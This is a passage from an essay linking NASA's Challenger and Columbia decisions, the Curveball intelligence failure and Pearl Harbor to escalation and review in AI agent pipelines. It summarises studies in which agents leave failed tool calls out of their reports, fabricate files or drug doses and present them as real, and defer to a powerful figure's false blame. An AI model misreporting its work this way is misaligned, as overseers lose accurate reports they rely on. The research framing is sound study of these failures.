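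NASA's managers objected strongly. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, said the data did not change the accepted case for flying, and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" George Hardy, a senior engineering manager in Alabama, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who managed the boosters for Thiokol, at first supported his engineers, but then asked for five minutes off the line.

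The Utah group muted its line for about half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason later said the managers had a technical reason to reconsider, because O-rings with large pieces cut out of them had still sealed in tests. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. Kilminster returned to the call and read a recommendation to launch. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke.

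According to Vaughan, nobody in Alabama or Florida knew that the engineers in Utah still objected. McDonald, in Florida, was arguing for a delay, but he could not hear the discussion in Utah either. The engineers didn't know that people at the other two sites were expecting NASA to call off the launch. If they had known, one of them might have answered the final question differently.

Nobody had told the officials who approved the launch about Thiokol's first recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission concluded that these officials would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. That may be right, but a fuller account might not have alarmed them. Vaughan found that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the boosters, not a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing on the call,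 in keeping with NASA's norms about who could speak during an engineering decision.

### Proving that it was unsafe

In a normal launch review, the contractor had to show that its part of the shuttle was ready to fly, but that night the engineers had to show that it wasn't. Lund testified that Thiokol had always been in the opposite position and that he recognized the change only days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that such proof was impossible, since five of the seals had held even on Challenger's last flight.

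The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the data show only that the chance of disaster is between 1% and 40%. Reviewers will stop the launch if they require proof of safety, but let it go ahead if they require proof of danger.

The engineers could have made a better case with data they already had. They compared two damaged flights, one cold and one warm, which made temperature look irrelevant. After the accident, a chart of temperature against damage for every launch, including the many with no damage, showed the link with cold.

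The undamaged cases matter because failure rates can't be calculated without them. Suppose two infusion pumps in a hospital have failed, one in a cold storeroom and one on a warm ward. From those two cases alone, temperature seems to make no difference. But if the storeroom has 2 pumps and the warm wards have 200, the failure rate is 50% in the storeroom and 0.5% on the wards.

Vaughan believes the chart would have stopped the launch, because it would have met NASA's standard for quantitative evidence. But the engineers would still have been extrapolating from 53°F to much colder conditions, so Mulloy might have disputed the chart too. In her account, people were working in a hurry in a situation they had never faced, so they relied on their usual routines. The chart was missing because nobody thought of drawing it, not because anyone suppressed it. She thinks rigorous numbers are a sensible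 requirement for a decision to launch, but that in unprecedented conditions the intuition of the experts closest to the hardware should have been enough to stop one.

### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

Seventeen years later, engineers wanted the military to photograph Columbia's left wing in orbit, because they couldn't estimate the damage reliably without knowing where the foam had hit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* identifies three separate requests for images.

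| Date in January 2003 | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | Bob Page, who led the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida | Hale phoned a military representative on the 22nd, and Linda Ham ended the effort |
| 21st | Bob White, a manager at a contractor, for employees on the Debris Assessment Team | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston | Austin asked the military what it would take, and Ham ended this effort too |
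| 21st | Rodney Rocha, for the whole Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, a manager in Rocha's engineering department | Shack sent word that the managers responsible for the shuttle were not asking for pictures |

Hale and Austin went outside the official channel. Austin described his call as gathering information, but the military began preparing. On the morning of the 22nd, Austin told Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, what he and Hale had done. She asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for pictures, and none knew of one. She didn't ask the Debris Assessment Team, the group analysing the strike. NASA made and cancelled its request within 90 minutes, and a NASA liaison later asked the military to help ensure that future requests came through official channels.

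Rocha's request failed less visibly. Requests were supposed to go through the mission's managers, but they had taken little part in the team's work, so the engineers went through their own department. As a result, managers saw the pictures as something the engineers would like to have rather than something the mission needed. The eventual refusal was partly a response to Hale's call, and Ham later said she hadn't known that the team wanted pictures. But when the team heard that there would be none, it took this as a final answer to its own request.

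The team also heard that only a "mandatory need" would justify asking the military for pictures. When the investigators later asked what that meant, most members shrugged. The team needed the pictures to show how serious the damage was, but first had to show that it was serious enough to justify them.

Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and recalling NASA's safety posters, which urged staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. The next day, an official in mission operations offered to try to get the pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because he expected the same managers to refuse again without definitive data. The team considered adding a slide about pictures to its briefing on the 24th but dropped the idea.

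Ham said she made the decision because nothing could be done about any damage, turning the shuttle would interrupt experiments, and earlier pictures had been poor. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph, and the Board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out. On the 29th, a senior official at headquarters accepted a military offer of pictures, but only at low priority because managers had already ruled out a safety problem, and the military never took any.

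### Where an alarm can stop

These two cases suggest that an alarm has to get through five steps:

1. Somebody notices the problem.
2. They judge it serious enough to report, and themselves qualified to report it.
3. They have a channel to someone who can act.
4. Their case meets that person's standard of proof.
5. They get an answer to the question they asked.

If an alarm must pass through five steps, and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, the alarm gets through about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An organization can therefore be fairly good at every step and still miss most warnings.

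In both cases, people noticed the warning signs early, and NASA's greater difficulties came afterward. The day after Columbia's launch, photo analysts saw footage of the foam strike. Thiokol's engineers met within hours of hearing the cold forecast for Challenger's launch.

People can keep a concern to themselves even when they aren't afraid, because they believe somebody better placed will speak. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes engineers on the Challenger call who had important information but didn't share it. Some had the wrong specialism or hadn't worked on the O-rings recently, and some assumed that others had better data. During Columbia's flight, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center worried that the shuttle might have to land with two flat tyres, and they arranged simulations after hours. Their worries never reached the Mission Management Team. When reporters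 later asked why, the engineers answered that people "need to stick to their expertise".

At the third step, safety staff could have provided a second channel. Nobody thought to invite them to the Challenger call. They attended the Columbia meetings but only listened and agreed.

The standard of proof depended partly on who was speaking. Engineers with less standing needed numbers to persuade the shuttle's managers, but the managers accepted Calvin Schomburg's assurance that the foam strike was a maintenance matter without demanding an analysis. Schomburg was an expert on the shuttle's tiles and had good connections among the managers, but he was not an expert on the carbon panels at the front of the wing.

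At both critical meetings, somebody asked whether anyone had anything to add. Thiokol's engineers later testified that they were intimidated by management's authority, were used to leaving decisions to managers and lacked the quantitative data to object further. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators that they feared ridicule from colleagues and managers. By then they also had reason to think speaking up would be useless. A general invitation to speak at the end of a meeting does little to remove these obstacles, which is one reason some organizations have formal procedures for dissent.

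### The threshold for escalating

Escalation means passing a decision or warning to someone with more authority to act on it. It has a cost, since it takes that person's time and may delay the work. A component that escalates everything saves nobody any effort. The standard rule is to compare the two costs:

escalate when p × C > c,

where p is the probability of an error, C is the cost of the error and c is the cost of escalating. The threshold for p is therefore c/C. If an error costs 100 and an escalation costs 2, the threshold is 2%.

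Suppose a component in the hospital pipeline is wrong 3% of the time but estimates its error rate at 1.5%. It calculates an expected loss of 1.5 per decision from staying silent and 2 from escalating, so it stays silent. The true expected loss from silence is 3. Over 1,000 decisions, the component makes 30 errors, for a total loss of 3,000, when escalating every decision would have limited the loss to 2,000. It applied the right rule but underestimated its error rate by 1.5 percentage points. When errors are very harmful, escalation is worthwhile even at a low error rate, so a little overconfidence can keep a component silent when it should escalate.

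Under this rule, demanding proof of danger is a mistake because it sets the threshold near 100%, however much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm. A few hours of lost experiments would have been worth accepting for even a small chance of saving Columbia's crew. Ham's belief that nothing could be done is a more serious objection, because the rule assumes that an alarm prevents the error. If the recipient can or will act on only one alarm in four, an alarm does a quarter as much good on average. The threshold in the example then rises from 2% to 8%, so engineers who stop reporting because nobody listens may be following the rule correctly.

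### How models decide whether to escalate

A model can be put in a pipeline without being told how serious an error would be, but it will still behave as though it had some threshold for escalating to a human. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured this threshold in eight models. The models predicted real human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each case came with a statement of how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

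All the models escalated less when the stated accuracy was higher, but their thresholds were very different. The table gives the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, and how many times worse an error would have to be than an escalation for that threshold to be right.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
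| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite value |

The figures come from straight lines fitted to noisy data, so only large differences between models matter much. In the hospital example, an error is as bad as 50 escalations, so a component should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 98%. At 97%, six of these eight models would usually act on their own. Size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A developer who replaces one model with another from the same company may unintentionally change how often the pipeline escalates.

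DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy statements and used each model's escalation rates to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Errors on different types of case can cancel out in a model's average. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high when judging whether online comments were toxic.

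They also tested whether they could correct the threshold by telling models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, giving them more room to reason, or doing both. They then scored each model on how often it made the better choice between acting and escalating.

| Model | No help | Told the costs | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
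| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Extra training worked best. After Qwen3.5-9B had trained on worked examples of the cost calculation, it chose correctly almost every time, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training. But the calculation requires the model's accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju withheld that figure in two of the tasks, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact figure matters more, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught the model the rule but not how reliable its own answers were. The component that puts its 3% error rate at 1.5% has the same fault, and real tasks seldom come with the true figure.

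Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, looks for the missing figure in the model's output as it works. In this design, a small "junior" model starts a task while a separate program estimates its chance of success from signals such as how evenly it is torn between possible next words. If the estimate falls too low, a stronger "senior" model takes over. At the end of a task, the junior should hand over when its chance of being right is below

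q − c/C,

where q is the senior's chance of being right. If the senior is never wrong, this is the same rule as before. If the senior is right 97% of the time, the threshold in the hospital example falls from 98% to 95%, and a junior with a 3% error rate should keep the decision. Escalating to someone no more reliable only adds cost.

Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where acting and escalating have the same expected loss, the expected loss from misjudging the junior's chance of success is at most C times the average size of the misjudgement. The most damaging cases occur when the junior is confidently wrong. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some failing cases the signals of success. As the share of failures disguised in this way rose from 0% to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A manager who judged the system by its number of alarms would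 therefore have thought it was improving.

The test on real models was small, with 257 programming tasks and one pair of Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are old by the standards of late 2026. The junior solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the senior 80.9%. With a fixed threshold, the junior handed over 37% of tasks, on average less than a third of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together, the two models generated slightly less text than the junior would have alone, though generating text with the larger model takes more compute. The senior also failed 43 of the 97 tasks the junior failed, so even perfect escalation would have left those unsolved. The estimate of success was better than chance but far from reliable, partly because some wrong answers came with very little sign of doubt.

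### Agents that don't report failure

Reporting a problem ought to be easier for an agent whose file won't open than for a model that is unsure of a prediction, because the agent has an error message while the model has to estimate its own reliability. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed. A judge model compared the final reports with what honest ones would have disclosed.

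| What went wrong | What the agent left out of its report | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | The failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-K2) |
| The file lacked the information needed | The gap | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama-3.1-405B) | 90.0% (Kimi-K2) |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was not | That it had used the other file | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama-3.1-405B) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
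| There was no tool for downloading a file | The failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| The file to download did not exist | The failed download | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

When the file did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if its report or the file contained any hint that the contents were made up, so the figure doesn't depend on a strict standard of honesty. GPT-5 always gave such a hint in these cases, possibly because OpenAI had trained it against deception, but it failed to mention a broken reading tool in 62.5% of cases.

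The agents often had the relevant fact. One agent looking for a drug's dose recorded in its log that it had found none, then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. It passed the first of the five steps and failed after that. Guo and colleagues call this upward deception, after research on employees who hide bad news from superiors to protect their image or avoid punishment. An engineer at Langley did something milder when he sent his favourable landing simulations to a wide audience and the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers. But Guo and colleagues' definition requires only that the final report indicate success when the full record shows failure, so their results don't establish that an agent meant to mislead anyone. They suggest that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents treat error messages as minor glitches.

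Some problems went unreported because of the answer format. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from several options, which may leave no obvious place to say that a file wouldn't open. When the researchers removed the format from the first two kinds of task, the share of unreported problems fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Developers use fixed formats because they make handoffs predictable, so a pipeline is likely to have many of them. A designer could keep the format and add a field where the agent can report failures.

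Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the same three models still left out between 25% and 50% of the problems. In the hospital pipeline, agent B might fail to open the manufacturer's safety notices but still report that it had found nothing of concern. The orchestrator couldn't tell that report from one based on a successful search. NASA's managers could learn of an unspoken objection only by asking the person who held it, but a failed attempt to open a file leaves an error in the software's log whether or not the agent mentions it. The pipeline can send that error straight to the orchestrator.

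## Reviewers who see only what they are shown

Organizations rely on people to report their own problems, but they also appoint reviewers to look for them. A reviewer who gets the facts from the people under review can easily miss whatever those people missed, and a second reviewer who gets the same facts may add very little.

### Seven boards and one set of facts

Before each shuttle launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings at ascending levels of the agency. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed those parts next, followed by the manager of the whole shuttle programme in Houston. About two weeks before launch, the results went to a board chaired by NASA's head of space flight. A chart in the Commission's records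 lists seven boards that reviewed Challenger's boosters, as well as a final check the day before launch.

NASA had designed the review process to counter structural secrecy by bringing all parts of the organization together before a launch. Engineers distributed their analyses in advance and presented them in person. According to Vaughan, people from outside the work group, whose only job was to find flaws, then criticized the analyses aggressively.

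Challenger passed its review on 15 January 1986, 13 days before the accident. The paperwork for the whole chain of reviews was several inches thick and didn't mention the O-ring problem. Jesse Moore, who chaired the top board, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, did not know about Lawrence Mulloy's launch constraint, or that he had waived it six times in a row.

They could have learned of the problem in two other ways. Engineers from Thiokol and NASA's Marshall center had been testing the joints during 1985 with growing concern, but they didn't report to Aldrich's level. Each review also covered anomalies from earlier flights, but the material for Challenger's review left out the ones involving O-rings.

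Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" and that the review records would show it, but the Commission found that nobody had told the top board how serious the problem was. Vaughan's explanation makes Mulloy's answer easier to understand. In earlier years the booster group had repeatedly defended its position with measurements, and top administrators and safety officials had come to accept that the joints were safe enough. By January 1986 neither Thiokol's managers nor Marshall's seem to have considered the erosion critical, so they had little reason to bring it up again.

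The reviewers could hardly have found the problem themselves. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers received far more paperwork about them than they could read, so they relied on briefings from the work groups. Vaughan argues that this information dependency limited what they could challenge. A sharp reviewer could spot weak arguments only in the charts they were shown. A House of Representatives committee that also investigated the accident similarly concluded that a review could not be expected to stop a flight over a design flaw that the project's managers had already accepted.

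### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss a given fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

Now suppose both reviewers read the same summary, which omits the fault in 8% of cases. When the fault is missing from the summary, neither reviewer can find it. In the other 92% of cases, they both miss it 1% of the time as before. The total is

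0.08 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.0892,

so they jointly miss about 8.9% of faults, almost nine times as many. A third reviewer reduces this only to 8.1%, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 8%.

Giving one of the two reviewers the full record helps much more. The reviewer with the summary misses 17.2% of faults (the 8% that the summary omits and a tenth of the rest), and the reviewer with the record misses 10%. Together they miss 1.7%.

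| Arrangement | Faults that every reviewer misses |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, both with the full record | 1.0% |
| Two reviewers, both with the summary | 8.9% |
| Three reviewers, all with the summary | 8.1% |
| One reviewer with the summary, one with the full record | 1.7% |

The last row assumes that a fault is as easy to find in 300 pages as in half a page, which is unlikely. But this arrangement would be worse than two reviewers sharing a summary only if the reviewer with the record missed more than half of all faults.

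### One source who looked like several

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They had previously judged only that it could have them. They changed their judgment mainly because an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, described mobile laboratories for producing biological agents. After the US-led invasion in 2003, inspectors found no evidence of such laboratories. In May 2004, the CIA declared his reports fabricated and withdrew them.

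No American agency had questioned him directly about his claims. The National Security Archive, citing CBS News, identifies him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999. German intelligence officers interviewed him and refused the Americans access, saying he wouldn't talk to them. The Germans passed their notes to an intelligence service in the Pentagon, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

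The Pentagon service saw its job as passing on reports and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but they couldn't tell from the reports whether he had seen what he described. Each group could therefore assume that the other had checked whether he was honest. The October estimate called him "credible", which apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, though most readers would have taken it as a judgement of his honesty.

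Some people who dealt with Curveball had doubts. An American official who met him in May 2000 for a medical test thought he had a bad hangover and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the Germans were describing him as out of control. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

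Structural secrecy only partly explains why the estimate mentioned none of this. The CIA's weapons analysts knew about these doubts and discounted them. But analysts at other agencies didn't receive the CIA's messages about the trouble handling him, and the officials who read the estimate had no way of knowing that anyone was worried.

A more serious warning came around the time the agencies published the estimate. A German representative told the head of a CIA division over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The division head passed this on but didn't think it very important, because he didn't know how much depended on Curveball and assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

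In December, one of the division's officers argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that the agency shouldn't rely on him. A weapons analyst disagreed just as strongly. The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst, whom he considered the "master" of the case. He depended on her for the knowledge he needed to review her judgement.

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the mobile laboratories to the United Nations. He later said the head of the CIA had assured him the intelligence was "solid", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. The German officer in charge of the case told the newspaper that his service had always said the intelligence was unproven. But the Germans had agreed in December to let the Americans use it publicly.

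The estimate attributed its claim about the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Other evidence seemed to support Curveball's account, but none of it independently established that the laboratories existed.

| Apparent support | Why it added little |
|---|---|
| One report from another asylum seeker | He contradicted it after the invasion |
| One report from a source connected to an Iraqi opposition group | The Pentagon service had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report |
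| Confirmation that buildings were where Curveball said they were | He could have visited them without seeing any weapons work |
| American contractors found that his design worked | This showed that such a laboratory was possible, not that Iraq had one |
| Several foreign services judged his main claims reliable | They were assessing the same man's account |
| Troops found two trailers in 2003, and Curveball recognized some of the parts | The confirmation came from Curveball himself, and the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen |

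The analysts also had evidence against Curveball that didn't come from him. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that the mobile laboratories supposedly used at one site. The analysts set this aside because the rest of his story seemed plausible, and they suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for studying AI agents that work together in companies, lists 13 risks, including both of the main problems in this case. False corroboration from shared provenance occurs when several confirmations go back to one source but count as independent. For example, three departments approve a proposal because of figures on the same dashboard, and they are recorded as having confirmed it independently. Expert minority suppression occurs when a reviewer with better evidence objects, but the final record leaves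 out both the objection and the evidence. Ma and colleagues define and illustrate these two risks but didn't test them, so the paper doesn't show how often AI agents fail in either way.

### How independent AI reviewers are

Even if AI reviewers read separate evidence and never communicate, they may make the same mistakes because they are copies of one model or learned from similar data. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute. They distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce an error by talking to one another. In their example of monoculture collapse, a company builds five fraud-detection agents from the same model. Criminals find wording that the model misreads, all five agents approve the transactions, and the company takes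 their agreement as a sign of safety.

The example is invented, and the report is a risk analysis, not an experiment. But other researchers have measured how often models make the same errors, usually by having them judge the quality or correctness of a text. A common way to summarize the results is the effective number of judges,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the actual number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and n equals k. If the judges always err together, ρ is 1 and the whole panel is worth one judge.

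*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

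As a panel grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. At a correlation of 0.39, even 1,000 judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. The reviewers in the earlier example, who share a summary that omits 8% of faults, have a correlation of about 0.42 even though they are otherwise independent. So a shared summary can make two different reviewers about as correlated as the judges in the nine-judge panel.

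Using models from different companies probably reduces shared errors, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more of them among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. But the paper also found more shared errors among accurate models, even though its measure counted only cases in which both models were wrong. Hossain and colleagues likewise found the strongest dependence among highly accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers.

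Accurate reviewers are still worth having, even if they miss the same faults. Two reviewers who both miss the same 2% of faults do better than two independent reviewers who each miss 20%, because the independent pair together misses 4%. The danger is treating agreement between the accurate reviewers as two separate pieces of evidence.

Some of the measured correlation may also come from mistakes in the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different, cheaper kind of model built for judging. It lists several possible causes, including similar training, overly literal reading, and disagreement among the human graders whose scores defined the right answers. If a human grader made a mistake, two judges that both got the item right would appear to share an error.

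### When a reviewer has evidence but doesn't use it

The calculation with the shared summary assumes that reviewers use the full record when they have it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally that a draft answer can keep an AI reviewer from using that record.

Gong and colleagues tested pairs of agents in which the first drafted an answer and the second gave the final one. The second agent had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a description of a database. They ran the second agent with and without the first agent's message, using five sets of questions and five models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. The second agent answered correctly without the message in 2,667 cases. In 297 of these (11.1%), it gave a wrong answer after seeing the message. The rate was 32% in the worst combination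 of model and question set.

In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, the second agent had switched to the exact wrong answer in the message, so the messages did more than distract it. In one control, GPT-4o-mini reconsidered database questions without seeing the message. It abandoned a right answer only twice, compared with 17 times when it saw the message.

Several obvious precautions failed. Labelling the message as unverified output from a tool made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the second agent to put its evidence first. Letting it answer before it saw the message didn't help either, because it changed its answer afterwards. Better drafting models made fewer errors, but the second agent could still copy the ones that remained.

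Hiding the message altogether also removes correct messages, which usually help. When the first agent was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. To avoid lowering accuracy overall, a filter that removed suspicious messages would have to be right about 66% of the time on one set of questions and 94% on another. A pipeline could avoid some of this loss by having the reviewer answer without the draft, saving that answer, and using ordinary code to compare it with the draft. A disagreement would then be a reason to investigate instead of a chance for the reviewer to change its answer. Gong and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

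A reviewer may also look at less evidence when a powerful person has already offered an explanation. Ma and colleagues tested this with ten models in a simulated company, where agents had to find the cause of a technical incident that someone had wrongly blamed on an outside supplier. The agents' official report blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when that person was an intern, and in 20.0% when it was a vice-president with power over the reviewer. With the vice-president, the agents also opened fewer of the records that would have shown the real cause. GPT-5.6 Terra never blamed the supplier in its 12 runs with this vice-president, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning did so in eight of its 12.

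A smaller test suggested that the vice-president's power mattered more than the title, but its 48 runs were too few to settle the question. The researchers then added an independent check of the evidence before the agents could publish their report. The false accusation didn't appear in any of 20 new runs with one model. That is encouraging, but if the true failure rate were 14%, all 20 runs would still succeed about 5% of the time.

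In another of their experiments, one reviewer in the company had the policy documents needed to judge a contract, but the pipeline sent the contract to a different reviewer in 149 of 240 runs. The agents that chose the reviewer often favoured one that sounded confident over one that had the evidence. Including a well-informed reviewer in a pipeline therefore doesn't ensure that it receives most of the work.

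### Authority to send work back

Giving a reviewer more power doesn't supply evidence it lacks. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested the effect of that power by having teams of AI agents write business reports on 43 laptops. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, drawn from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3. Two teams with the same models in the same roles reported on each laptop. One team's manager could only comment, while the other's could reject work and order up to two revisions.

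The teams whose managers could order revisions did slightly worse. A panel of AI judges rated their reports 4.62 out of 5 for usefulness on average, compared with 4.72 for the other teams' reports, and also rated them as less clearly written. These teams generated and processed about 50% more text, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could".

The revisions seem to explain the difference. The first drafts hedged no more than the other teams' reports. When the manager asked for changes, the writer typically kept about 88% of the draft, softened its claims and added qualifications. The writers appear to have taken the criticism as a reason to sound less sure rather than to check anything.

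Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when a manager can verify the work and does harm when it can only offer opinions. The second claim has some support, but the experiment didn't really test the first. The researchers could check only the laptops' specifications exactly, and 85 of the 86 reports had them all right, so a manager had almost nothing to correct.

The quality scores are also weaker evidence than a panel of five judges suggests, because the judges were the same five models that wrote the reports and may share a dislike of hedging that readers don't have. When two people compared 20 pairs of reports, they preferred the ones without ordered revisions 54% of the time, which is close to chance. More hedging could even be an improvement if the original claims were too confident. For a safety review, whether the manager caught serious errors would matter much more than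 whether the reports read well.

### What a reviewer needs

The lesson of the Flight Readiness Review applies to AI pipelines because its reviewers' main weakness was where they got their facts. A reviewer needs its own access to the evidence and the ability to choose what to look at. Columbia's investigators later recommended an independent technical authority for NASA for similar reasons. In the hospital pipeline, the reviewer agent should be able to search the maintenance records and safety notices itself. If it can open only the passages that agents A and B cite, they still decide what it sees. Checking only the pipeline's final action isn't enough either, since that action can be acceptable even when a handoff was damaged.

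This kind of access is easier to provide in a pipeline than it was at NASA, where a reviewer would have needed weeks to repeat an engineer's analysis. Independence may be harder to get, because agent B and the agent that reviews its work may be the same model, while NASA's reviewers at least had different training and experience. If that model tends to misread a certain kind of safety notice, the reviewer can open the original notice and misread it too.

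A pipeline's designer can measure how often reviewers miss the same faults by planting known ones. Suppose the hospital plants 200 faults and each of two reviewers misses 20. If their errors are independent, both should miss about two of the same faults. If they share 12 misses, approval from both should reassure the hospital only a little more than approval from one.

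## When there is too much information to notice what matters

A reviewer who reads the full 300-page record has every fact that a summary would leave out, but may not notice the one that matters. The classic study of this problem is about Japan's attack on the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The attack on Pearl Harbor, which killed more than 2,400 Americans, came as a surprise even though American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for over a year. Investigators later found many apparent warnings, and in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why nobody had acted on them. Borrowing terms from communication engineering, she called evidence that points to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it noise. In her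 view, the Americans had the relevant materials but also "a plethora of irrelevant ones".

In the most famous signal, a message of 24 September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. In hindsight, this looks like preparation for a bombing raid. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and other ports, and officers in Washington could explain the five areas as Japanese thoroughness or a way to shorten reports. On the morning of the attack, radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell. The officer they telephoned assumed these were American bombers due from California.

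Much of the noise that obscured the warnings about Pearl Harbor was accurate. Many reports pointed to a Japanese attack in South-East Asia, and Japan did attack Malaya and the Philippines at almost the same time as Hawaii. An analyst could therefore read those reports correctly and still miss Pearl Harbor.

Wohlstetter argued that signals become clear only after a disaster, because the disaster shows people which ones to look for. Similarly, anyone who now reads about the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest on the same page sees a connection that was much harder to see in the summer of 2001, when the two reports were among hundreds of others.

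Secrecy also helps explain the surprise at Pearl Harbor. To hide the fact that the United States could read Japan's messages, officers took the translations to a few senior officials in Washington, waited while they read them, and took them back. These officials had too much information to interpret well, and they couldn't easily compare one week's messages with another's. The commanders in Hawaii had too little information and never saw the message about the five areas.

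### Whether such failures are inevitable

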